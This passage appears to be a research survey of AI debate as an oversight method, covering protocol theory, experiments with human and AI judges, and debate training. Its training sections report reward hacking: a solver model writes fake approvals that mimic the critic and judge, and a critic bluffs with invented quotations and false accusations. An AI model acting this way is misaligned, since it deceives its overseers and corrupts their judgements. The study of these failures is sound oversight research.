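The sensitivity protocol's guarantee holds for every question, while those of prover-estimator debate hold only on average over many questions. Alice can't save her lies for a rare but important case, because Bob has the same minimum chance of exposing a false claim on every question. Developers can also rerun the debate about one important answer until they are confident in it.

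The protocol also requires much less of Bob than prover-estimator debate, where he can lose if Alice planted the flaw herself. Here he doesn't need to know where the flaw is. He only has to understand how the subclaims support the conclusion, solve the linear program and pick at random. A simple program could do this, as long as Alice can't predict its random choices.

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both sides, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. Li and colleagues expect training to be more stable when each side has a dominant strategy, but they report no training experiments.

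The term is slightly too strong for Bob's random picks, because if he knew which subclaim was false, he would do better to choose it every time. The proof shows that picking at random guarantees him a minimum chance of success, whatever Alice does.

### Why smaller steps don't make a long proof easier to check

A long proof can pass the sensitivity test at every split and still take a lot of work to check. If Alice splits a proof of 1,000 necessary steps all at once, the sensitivity is 1,000. She could instead divide it in half, then divide one half in half, and so on. Each split then has only two necessary parts, so its sensitivity is 2, well below a limit of 4. But reaching a single step takes ten splits, and 2^10 is 1,024, so Bob's chance of finding one false step is about 1 in 1,000 either way.

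The obfuscated arguments that Barnes and Christiano built from coin flips have this structure, so Bob finds the flaw no more often than an honest debater would by guessing under the older rules. But with the new protocol, developers can work out how many debates they need. With ten splits, they need about 3,070 debates for a 95% chance of exposing the flaw.

The limit on sensitivity therefore requires a limit on depth too. If developers allowed a sensitivity of 4 at each of ten splits, the guaranteed chance would fall below one in a million. Li and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between accepting sensitive arguments and using more computation to verify them.

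### A lower bound for every protocol that can only ask

Li and colleagues prove that better rules can't find the flaw much faster if human judgement is a black box, meaning that the only way to learn how a person would judge something is to ask them.

Their theorem covers the easiest version of the task, in which an honest Bob and the judge act as a single checker. This checker sees the whole tree of subclaims, can question Alice in any way, and can ask for m human judgements. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ and all the questions at the bottom of the tree are different, then some change to the human answers would reverse the conclusion but change the checker's chance of accepting it by at most m/ρ^d.

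The checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d judgements to be right at least 95% of the time in both situations. For a sensitivity of 4 and three splits, that is 58. The protocol's 190 debates are within a small constant factor of this minimum. The minimum applies to every tree of subclaims, not just the hardest ones.

The vote on 99 papers shows why so many questions are necessary. If there are three levels of such splits, with 66 parts in favour each time, the conclusion depends on 66^3 = 287,496 questions at the lowest level. Reversing the answers to 17^3 = 4,913 of them is enough to overturn it. A checker who asks 20 of the 287,496 at random will miss all the reversed answers about 71% of the time, and Alice can behave exactly as she would if the original answers were still correct.

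The theorem counts Bob's questions as well as the judge's, so it does not imply that people must make all these judgements themselves. If Bob can work out how a person would answer, he can do most of the checking and bring only one disputed step to the judge, as in the 2023 protocol. *Debate is efficient with your time* gives much lower figures because it counts only the judge's queries, though the total amount of checking can still be enormous.

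The bound also assumes that all the questions are different. If 99 subclaims reduce to the same question, one answer settles them all. Subclaims in real arguments often share evidence, for example when many papers use one dataset, so these arguments may be easier to check than the bound suggests.

Shared evidence can also make the combining rule wrong, as in the earlier example of nine tests based on one mistaken specification. If the subclaims say only that the tests pass, they can all be true while the program is faulty, and Bob will find nothing to challenge. If they say that each test correctly shows that the program is safe, all nine are false, and Bob will find an error in the first one he picks. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* examines a similar problem in the 2025 version of prover-estimator debate.

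### Ways around the bound

A protocol could avoid the bound if it had other information about the answers. It could in principle look inside the black box, but that would mean reading something like the source code of human judgement, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether a protocol could make better use of Bob's abilities, since the current one barely needs him.

Researchers studying protocols with a single AI have found two kinds of extra information that help when one wrong answer can change the result of a long computation. *How to Avoid Debate* shows that one check is enough if the answers come from a low-degree polynomial, which is a formula built from sums and products in which the powers stay small.

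The single AI, or prover, commits to one polynomial that encodes all the questions in the computation and another that encodes the answers. It proves that, if those answers are right, the computation reaches its conclusion. The verifier then picks a random point and checks that the two polynomials agree there with the real source of answers. If even one answer is false, this check fails at almost every point. For a million questions and a polynomial of degree 10, it could pass at no more than about ten million points, out of at least 2^128 if developers choose a typical security level.

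This method can work for a database, which people can convert into such a polynomial. It is hard to see how it could work for human judgement, because most of the random points don't correspond to any meaningful question for a person to answer.

The other approach uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) have the source sign each answer it gives. The prover can then make a short proof that its computation used only signed answers. The verifier doesn't need to query the source, and the result can depend on every answer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) independently uses signed answers to let an AI prove a result without revealing confidential information.

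Signatures prevent Alice from inventing an answer, but the source still has to give every answer that the computation uses. A database can easily sign a million replies, but a person would have to do the work that debate was meant to avoid.

The security proof also assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard. Guan and colleagues question whether AI oversight should depend on such assumptions while AI is bringing them under closer scrutiny. They cite recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that if correct would make it possible to solve the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography in less than exponential time.

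*How to Avoid Debate* also covers robust computations, where the result stays correct even if a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. The verifier checks 2/ε answers at random (20 when ε = 10%) and misses a false result at most about 14% of the time, apart from a small chance that the prover breaks the cryptography. This robustness condition is a special case of low fractional block sensitivity in which every answer has the same weight. The method needs a complete description of the computation at the start, whereas Alice can invent her splits during the debate.

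The prover also mustn't know in advance which answers the verifier will check. Goldwasser and Kalai prove this matters even for a simple majority vote. Without signatures, no short set of public instructions lets everyone verify the result by a fixed, non-random procedure that uses far fewer questions than the vote itself. In the sensitivity protocol, Alice must commit to her answers before Bob makes his random pick.

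### Which real arguments pass the test

Arguments that combine many uncertain pieces of evidence do best on this test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of the published studies found effective. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be badly flawed to eliminate the majority, so the sensitivity is about 4. They expect many arguments in empirical science and law to have similarly low sensitivity.

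A few necessary steps are not a problem. A murder conviction requires proof that the defendant killed someone and that the killing was intentional, which gives a sensitivity of 2. If several witnesses support each point, splitting that point further may also give a low sensitivity. The problem is long chains in which every step is necessary, such as mathematical proofs and step-by-step traces of a computer program.

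Redundancy can make some arguments more robust. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests rephrasing a question, or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps if the errors come from careless judges, but not if a proof contains a false step. Everyone who judges that step correctly will agree that it is false, and the debaters still have to find it among thousands of others.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for proofs, a language in which a computer can check every step. Debate would then cover only the parts that require human judgement. In the pull request example, a computer might verify that a function meets its specification, while the debaters argue about whether the specification describes what the users want. This division works only if someone can state the part the computer checks in a formal language.

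Many safety claims are also sensitive, because they assert that nothing is wrong anywhere. *How to Avoid Debate* opens with the example of a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If the contract has 1,000 passages, the sensitivity is 1,000.

Developers could settle for a weaker claim. If the contract only has to be correct in 950 passages, and Alice says all 1,000 are correct, it takes 51 errors to prove her wrong and the sensitivity falls to about 20. The weaker claim may be good enough if the errors are minor and scattered, but it doesn't protect against an AI that writes 999 good passages and one passage that lets the other party take the client's money.

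## What experiments with human and AI judges show

Most experiments on debate use a much simpler game than the recursive protocols. Two people or two language models make a few short statements, one arguing for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and a judge picks an answer. The AI debaters described here were not trained to win, so the results show how judges respond to ordinary arguments, not to a debater that has learned the judge's weaknesses. Unlike the OpenAI physics debates, most of these experiments report how often the judges were right.

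### Hidden stories and lone advisers

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, published a year later by researchers at New York University, reported more success. Debaters read a science fiction story of about 28,000 characters, while the judge saw only a question about the story, two possible answers, the debaters' arguments and short quotations. The software highlighted every genuine quotation, so a debater could choose misleading passages but couldn't invent them.

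Nineteen people took part, including 12 members of the university's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the debates. The researchers compared this with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who argues for the right answer in half of the sessions and the wrong answer in the other half. Judges were right 74% of the time after consultancy, although these sessions contained nearly 50% more text. When GPT-4 played the experts, judges did equally well with debate and consultancy.

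Consultancy imitates a bad case of RLHF, in which an AI argues for a wrong answer and nobody objects. Comparing consultancy with debate shows what an opponent adds, but not whether debate is better than believing the AI, because real AI systems aren't wrong exactly half the time.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, made that comparison in a preliminary experiment with 192 people. The participants answered difficult two-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that was right 75% of the time on its own. People who could chat with the model were right 69% of the time, and those who also read a short AI-written case for each answer were right 73% of the time. This one-turn debate therefore did no better than accepting the model's own answers.

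Open consultancy is a harder baseline to beat because the AI argues for the answer it prefers. Recchia and colleagues knew of no public test with human judges and a frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

Results also depend on whether the debaters have information the judge lacks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reviews two studies from 2024. Khan, Hughes and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges when only the debaters could read the source text, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. Kenton and colleagues also tested questions with no hidden text, where debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. It could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as the debaters.

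When debaters can read a text that is hidden from the judge, they have something useful to tell the judge, and quotations from the text are hard to fake. Without such a text, the judge may have to choose between two sets of plausible claims. Experiments with hidden texts may therefore understate the problem of cheap rebuttals in debates about, say, a research strategy, where there is nothing authoritative to quote.

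### How often people change their minds

Two recent studies asked people for an answer before and after a debate, so they show which way the debate moved each judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) included 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. They judged whether specific claims were true, such as one comparing how well cloth and surgical masks block the virus. Two copies of GPT-4o, both with access to reference sources, argued for three rounds. After each round, the judge could question either debater or ask for clarification.

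Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. The headline gain of 15.2 percentage points for mainstream judges is the gap between their final accuracy in the two formats. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, and consultancy lowered it by 7.5 points. Sceptical judges improved in both formats, and the 4.7-point gap between the formats was not statistically significant.

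The October 2026 comparison of human and AI judges used questions on scientific developments that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, debated in three statements each, with at most 100 words per statement. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who answered a question and then judged a debate on it. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% among 80 others who questioned a lone consultant.

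The published percentages from the two studies work out to the following numbers of sessions:

| Questions and format | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 74 | 43 | 331 |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 79 | 85 | 284 |
| Scientific developments, debate | 19 | 4 | 69 |
| Scientific developments, consultancy | 16 | 18 | 46 |

Debate moved more judges towards the truth than away from it, while consultancy moved about as many in each direction. Debate most clearly helped judges who started with the right answer. In 140 of the consultancy sessions on COVID-19, the consultant argued for a wrong answer to such a judge, and 71 of those judges switched. In debate, where an opponent could reply, only 43 of 283 such judges switched. The opponent's replies therefore cut the rate of these mistakes from 51% to 15%.

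Debate was less effective at correcting mistakes. Of the judges who started with a wrong answer, 55% still held it after a debate about COVID-19 and 65% after a debate about scientific developments. These percentages don't show whether each judge found the wrong side convincing or reached a stalemate, keeping their first answer because they couldn't choose between the two cases.

The 57.6% result is also close to what guessing would achieve. With 92 judges, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67%. Since the group started below 50%, judges who simply guessed again would have improved too. But 19 of the 23 judges who switched moved towards the truth, compared with the 13 or 14 expected if they had switched at random. The debates seem to have given the judges some information, though not enough to make their verdicts dependable.

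Judges' confidence was also better calibrated after debate than after consultancy. Lone consultants raised average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while accuracy fell slightly, whereas debates raised it from 58 to 68 and accuracy rose. Rahman and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying 50% would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

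### AI judges and their prior beliefs

The October 2026 comparison also gave the debates on scientific developments to AI judges. Each model answered, read the debate and answered again:

| Judge | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
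| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Among the five larger models, only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.044). Claude Sonnet 4's decline was not quite significant (p = 0.068); the model gave up a right answer 17 times and corrected a wrong one only five times. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, did significantly worse and ended with accuracy close to chance.

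Most of these models probably had the facts already, so the debate gave them little new information and mainly gave them reasons to doubt those facts. The human judges knew much less and could learn more from the debate. This fits the 2024 results with hidden texts, in which judges also learned things from the debaters that they couldn't have known beforehand. Most of the models were still right far more often than the people, so this doesn't show that people are better judges in general.

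The researchers then instructed the models to start from a true or a false general belief, for example that nobody has ever achieved controlled nuclear fusion. After the same debates, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with false ones. Neither change was significant on its own, but GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern. In contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with false beliefs rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told the models both to argue from an assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons. A model that kept its answer may just have been following the first instruction.

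Prior beliefs seem to matter even without such instructions. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and questions of opinion before a single AI judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Different pairs of models debated each question many times. When the debaters spoke in turn, the judge favored the same position in 86% of cases. Its own view of the question, or the real strength of one position, apparently mattered more than what the debaters said.

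The judge was biased towards the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models, as one would expect if it gives extra weight to an unanswered reply. Because these questions have no agreed answers, nobody can say whether the second speaker's replies improved the verdicts.

The same study offers some support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Models were more persuasive when they defended a position they had favoured beforehand, although another AI rated their arguments against their own views as clearer and more relevant. The models may have been more persuasive because the judge had learned many of the same opinions and was already inclined to agree with them. In that case, the advantage would disappear if the judge held a mistaken belief that the debaters didn't share.

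### Replies that make a weak judge worse

Comparing a debate with two separate speeches can show what rebuttals add. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) included this comparison in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They gave expert-level multiple-choice questions to pairs of models and kept about 620 on which the two disagreed and one was right. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B. On their own, the judges answered only 19.6% of the questions correctly.

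The judges were right 57.0% of the time after reading five turns of argument from each expert, written without seeing the other's case. After a five-turn debate between the same experts, they were right 49.2% of the time, about the same as picking an expert at random. Judges were less accurate after debate than after separate arguments in eight of the 12 combinations of judge, experts and question set. The largest drop was on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions, where GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 58.0% to 34.7% with one pair of experts.

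This is unusually direct evidence that an exchange of replies can leave a weak judge worse off. It doesn't prove that easily made rebuttals were the cause, because the judges may have lost track of a long, technical exchange, and nobody checked whether each reply answered the argument before it. Results this far below 50% also suggest that, on the hardest questions, the judges often found the wrong side more convincing, which is worse than being unable to decide.

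Jiang and colleagues propose replacing debate with disagreement resolution, which works as follows:

1. Each expert states an answer and argues for it.
2. Each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, meaning the premise or step on which the disagreement depends.
3. Each says how confident it now is, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge gives a verdict.

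The method gives a judge who can't follow the whole argument a single point to check. It was 62.1% accurate and beat debate in ten of the 12 combinations. The advantage was largest for the weakest judges. In another test with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, debate did slightly better with stronger judges.

The judge rarely had a crux to check, because the experts ended in agreement in 607 of 619 cases. GPT-4o-mini, the judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of those. The final answer therefore depended mostly on one expert convincing the other, and nearly all the mistakes came from both experts agreeing on a wrong answer. Always accepting the stronger expert's answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than disagreement resolution, though a judge may not know in advance which expert is stronger.

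A cheap rebuttal can still do harm under these rules if it fools the other expert. GPT-4o was especially easy to sway, changing its answer in 86% of its recorded decisions, and 36% of all its decisions were changes from the right answer to the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the experts are trying to find the truth. A dishonest expert could refuse to change its answer and wait for the other to give in. The researchers accept that their method is about as vulnerable to dishonesty as debate is.

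### When a few fact-checks help the wrong side

An experiment in April 2026 found that letting a judge check a few facts can do more harm than good, even though fact-checking seems an obvious remedy when a judge can't assess a debater's replies. For the experiment, an AI wrote one-page descriptions of three fictional worlds and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, read the description and debated each question for three rounds. The judge, either a third copy or the much smaller Llama 3 8B, hadn't read the description but could ask another model whether the text supported a particular statement. That model answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

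When the 70B model judged without any checks, the dishonest debater won 1.9% of the debates. It won 8.8% when the judge could make one check, 9.4% with two and 5.3% with five. With 20 checks, it won none of 39 debates. The 8B judge made more mistakes throughout, and the dishonest debater's win rate rose from 18.6% with no checks to 26.1% with two.

The author read the debates that a judge got right without checks but wrong with them, and found two causes for the errors. One, which accounted for about 60% of these cases with the 70B judge, was that the checking model wrongly answered "no" when the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater. For example, the judge asked whether the text said that a penalty was paid "without dispute". The text said that it was paid but didn't mention a dispute, so the answer should have been "not addressed".

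The other cause accounted for about 80% of the cases with the 8B judge. The judge checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, then treated its truth as support for the debater's whole case. Irrelevant truths work well as cheap rebuttals because they are easy to find, pass fact-checks and do nothing to settle the debate.

In the pull request example, looking up the version number was useful because the debaters had already narrowed their dispute to one that depended on that number. The Llama judges chose what to check themselves, and nothing ensured that the answer would matter. A better checking model would fix the wrongly rejected statements, but not the irrelevant ones. To fix those, the debaters need to agree beforehand on what each possible result would mean.

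With no checks, the 70B judge was right in 98% of the debates, even though it knew nothing about the fictional worlds. This is encouraging in one respect, because an untrained Llama debater evidently could rarely make a wrong answer sound as good as a right one. The result doesn't show how well a stronger or trained debater could do this.

### Stopping too soon

Judges in the New York University study could end a debate whenever they liked. In 33% of the debates they got wrong, they stopped after one round or immediately after switching to the other answer. Either way, the debaters had no chance to respond to the judge's final reasoning.

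Another round might have corrected some of these verdicts or produced another switch, but nobody continued the debates. The researchers also blamed the debaters for many of the errors. In 46% of the debates that ended with a wrong verdict, the honest side had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. They expect such errors to become rarer as debaters improve, but that would happen only if the judge could recognise the better argument.

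Longer conversations don't always end in more accurate answers. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study in which people chatted with an AI to answer factual questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. The extra messages need not have caused the mistakes, since people probably talk longer about questions they find hard. To measure the effect of extra rounds, researchers would have to assign the number of rounds at random.

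More time to investigate can also make people more confident in a wrong answer. In the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 people saw GPT-4's answers to questions on law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban, then spent about 20 minutes researching each one online. On average, they became more confident in the answer even when it was wrong. Many wrote that they had found nothing to contradict it. The experiment didn't involve debate, but a judge who treats an unrefuted claim as true could make the same mistake.

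The debaters also can't be relied on to stop when they have lost. Prasad and Nguyen found that both often expect to win. Instructing each model to think about why its opponent might win reduced the average rise in confidence during a debate from about 10 points to 3, but the experiment didn't test whether this made the models more willing to concede.

### What a forced choice hides

Most of these experiments made the judge choose one of two answers, so a judge with no idea which side was right still gave a verdict. Suppose that judges are right in 70 of 100 debates. The right side may have convinced them in those 70 and the wrong side in the other 30. Or 40 debates may have settled the question correctly and the other 60 ended in a stalemate, where the judges guessed and were right half the time. In the second case, developers could let the judge abstain and keep 40 reliable verdicts, but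 this wouldn't help in the first case because the judges who were wrong felt no doubt.

Confidence ratings recover some of this information. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* pooled human verdicts from several formats and discarded those below a chosen level of confidence. Accuracy rose from 61.3% for all verdicts to 74.0% for those with at least 75% confidence. At 85% confidence it was 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the verdicts remained. Many of the discarded verdicts were probably close to guesses. Even so, a quarter of the most confident verdicts were wrong, so some of the failures were not stalemates that the judge could have reported.

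Asking several judges may help with the guesses. When the researchers grouped the human judges in threes and took a majority vote, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because correct majorities gave way to a mistaken minority.

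Scoring can hide uncertainty even when a study records it. Recchia and colleagues let people give each answer a probability and counted exactly 50% as half a right answer. Someone who always says 50% because they are unsure then gets the same average score as someone who guesses, and only the probabilities show the difference.

A direct test for stalemates would need to follow the judge through the debate. It could use questions with a hidden text, so that the experimenters can confirm that a judge who had read everything would know the answer. The rest of the design might look like this:

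1. Ask the judge for a probability before the debate and after every statement, and allow "I can't tell" as a final verdict.
2. Stop some debates after the honest side has spoken and others after the dishonest side has.
3. Choose at random which debates continue for several more rounds.
4. In some debates, replace a sound rebuttal with one of the same length that sounds plausible but doesn't answer the argument.
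5. Record how many words and how much computing each side spends on its replies.

Suppose the judge gives the right answer an average probability of 80% just after the honest debater speaks and 30% just after the dishonest one does. If each side speaks last in half of the debates, the average is 55%, which looks like a small improvement on guessing. Separating the debates by final speaker would show that the judge mostly sides with whoever spoke last. The debaters are making progress if the gap between the two averages shrinks as the debate goes on, but not if it stays the same after ten more rounds.

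The substituted rebuttals would measure how much more a sound reply moves the judge than an empty one, which accuracy can't show. If a sound reply moves the judge by 30 percentage points and an empty one by 5, honest debaters have a large advantage and training should reward them for it. If both move the judge by 30 points, the empty reply is a cheap rebuttal in the full sense, and the record of words and computing would show how little it took to produce. Much of this test would need only small changes to the New York University design, which already records the judge's probability after every round.

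## What happens when debaters and critics are trained

Training makes replies that persuade the judge more likely in later debates, whether or not they are sound. An untrained model gets no such feedback, but trained debaters will probably learn to make up objections if made-up objections work on the judge.

Early attempts to train debaters used debates about stories that the judge couldn't read. Radhakrishnan's 2023 attempt did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael then reported that self-play did make judges more accurate, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024). In both attempts, each debater defended an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time, so the training taught models to argue for an answer but not to find one.

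### A solver, a critic and a fixed judge

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, in which the model had to find the answers itself. The questions resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high school contest. The researchers knew the answers but used them only to measure the results of debate training. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both Alice, who solved problems, and Bob, who criticised her solutions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

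A debate ran as follows:

1. Alice reasoned privately, then showed her solution and final answer.
2. Bob read the solution, reasoned privately and wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right.
4. Alice's reward was her share of the votes, and Bob's was the rest.

If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. In a longer version, Alice could reply to the critique before the judge voted.

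The researchers compared debate with two ways of training Alice without Bob. One rewarded her according to the judge's opinion of her solution (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF). The other checked her final answer against the known one, and its results gave a rough ceiling on what the judge-based methods could achieve. The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems on its own. Alice started slightly below that level and soon overtook the judge.

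| Source of Alice's reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 4 | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. This was a gain of only two percentage points, and the known-answer ceiling comes from a single run. The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but they warn that this figure is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

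The larger difference came after Alice's accuracy peaked. When the judge worked alone, her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, but with debate her accuracy stayed close to its peak. This matters because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

The researchers also measured how closely the judge's verdicts matched the truth, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. Accuracy can be misleading because if 75% of Alice's answers are right, a judge who accepts everything is right 75% of the time but gives her no reason to improve. The correlation fell steadily when the judge worked alone and held up much longer with debate.

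Alice's accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training. To see who was still learning, the researchers had earlier and later versions of the debaters play each other. Bob stopped clearly improving after about 25% of training, and Alice after about 40%. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had described, in which debaters forget how to catch lies. They don't know why debate didn't reach the ceiling.

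### Fake approval and real objections

When Alice trained without Bob, she learned to add comments to her solutions that sounded as if Bob or the judge had written them. Thirty percent of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments, and by 60% of the way through, nearly all did. Meanwhile, the judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

In one problem, nine letters arrive in order during the day, each placed on top of a pile, and a secretary types whichever letter is on top. Letter 8 is typed before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice assumed that letter 9 always comes first after lunch, followed by any selection of the first seven letters, which gives 2^7 = 128 orders. She then wrote lines in which Bob finds no flaw and the judge calls the argument clean, and the actual judge accepted her answer. But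 the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may type it after some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and summing over all selections gives 704.

Tricks like this may also carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the researchers trained Alice on only a fifth of the problems, the skills she learned from known answers carried over poorly, while what she learned from the judge's rewards carried over better. The researchers suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while a mathematical method helps with only some questions.

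Late in training, the fake approvals did not appear when Bob was there to object. Some of his critiques were good. In one debate, Alice found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a quantity could take an impossible value. Bob pointed this out in a few sentences, and the judge ruled against her.

Bob also learned to nitpick, for example by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. This sometimes won him a few votes but rarely a majority. When Alice correctly solved a problem about logarithms, he accused her of contradicting herself over a special case. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected the objection.

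In some runs, Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and in others they were to make the strongest case against Alice. He ended up nitpicking either way. Early in training he often conceded, but conceding gave the reward to Alice, and by the end he rarely did.

### How much bluffing a debate can survive

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. Bob now relied mostly on bluffs, which easily swayed the judge. He made up quotations from Alice's solution or falsely said she had misread the question, often in capital letters.

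Letting Alice reply raised the accuracy reached by training with the weakened judge to nearly that of training with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, a rebuttal made no difference. Her replies were not good examples of honest argument either, since they also contained capital letters and accusations.

In a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team says it mostly doesn't mind if Bob lies, because developers keep only Alice's first answer after training and discard everything else. The team sees Bob as a lawyer who argues as strongly as possible against every solution, so that Alice learns to write solutions that withstand his arguments.

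Some invented numbers show how far this can work. Suppose that without Bob the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, so being right gains Alice 30 percentage points:

| Bob's critiques | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Alice's gain from being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Expose real mistakes | 90% | 20% | 70 points |
| Bluffs that work half the time | 45% | 30% | 15 points |
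| Bluffs that always work | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

Bluffs that work equally well against right and wrong answers weaken Alice's incentive to be right, though they don't reward her for being wrong. Something close to the last row happened in preliminary runs without a word limit. Bob's critiques grew much longer, he won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed.

The researchers therefore warn that debate training will probably teach the players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the players can do. Limits of up to 150 words prevented the collapse, though at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The limits worked because this judge gave too much weight to length. They restrict sound critiques as much as bluffs, and they stop Bob from explaining an error if the explanation takes 200 words.

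Other remedies did worse. Preliminary versions that allowed draws, or used a critic that did not learn alongside Alice, did no better than the judge alone. Showing the judge two solutions and asking it to pick the better one led Alice to exploit the judge even faster.

During training, Alice learned to ignore an instruction to give convincing wrong answers, because solving the problem was an easier way to win. She reached about the same peak accuracy as before. This is a mild test, since a goal that a model has learned may be harder to remove than a sentence in its instructions. A Bob instructed to mislead the weakened judge kept bluffing throughout because the bluffs kept working.

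### Knowing the truth and getting the judge to accept it

In another experiment, the researchers kept Alice fixed and used the known answers to train Bob. One version rewarded him for correctly saying whether Alice was right, and he learned to do this reasonably well. The other rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the right verdict, whether by supporting or refuting Alice, and his progress was slow.

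The researchers conclude that learning to convince a judge of the truth after a flawed solution is much harder than learning to point out mistakes or exploit the judge's blind spots. Their experiment only partly supports this. It mixed flawed solutions with correct ones, so it doesn't show which kind caused the difficulty, and the researchers say its rewards aren't directly comparable with those of the main experiment. Learning may have been hard because the judge's votes were too random to learn from, or because the judge rarely changed its verdict.

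The rules also made judging harder. The verdict depended only on Alice's final answer, and bad reasoning sometimes leads to a right answer, so even after Bob exposed an error, the judge might have to solve the whole problem to know who had won. Debate is supposed to spare the judge that work by reducing a dispute to one small point.

### A theorem cited without proof

The judge's instructions put the burden of proof on Alice. She may use standard results from an undergraduate mathematics degree. If she relies on an advanced theorem, a paper or a competition solution without fully proving the result, the judge should rule her solution incorrect. The instructions warn that she might cite results that don't exist.

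Without this rule, a made-up theorem would be a very effective reply, because it takes one line to write and a judge with no search tool can't look it up. Requiring a proof uses up some of an honest solver's space, but a dishonest solver can't validly prove a false theorem.

The rule also rejects correct answers that use real theorems with long proofs. Because the judge decides which results count as advanced, Bob can always object that a familiar result needed proof. The rule was not enough on its own, since Alice still learned to fool the judge when she trained under it without Bob. The researchers report no comparison with the rule removed.

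### When a single critique improves the reward

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (May 2026) tested whether debate makes a weak judge's labels accurate enough to be worth using as rewards. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver infers a rule from examples of coloured grids. They did not train a model on the resulting labels.

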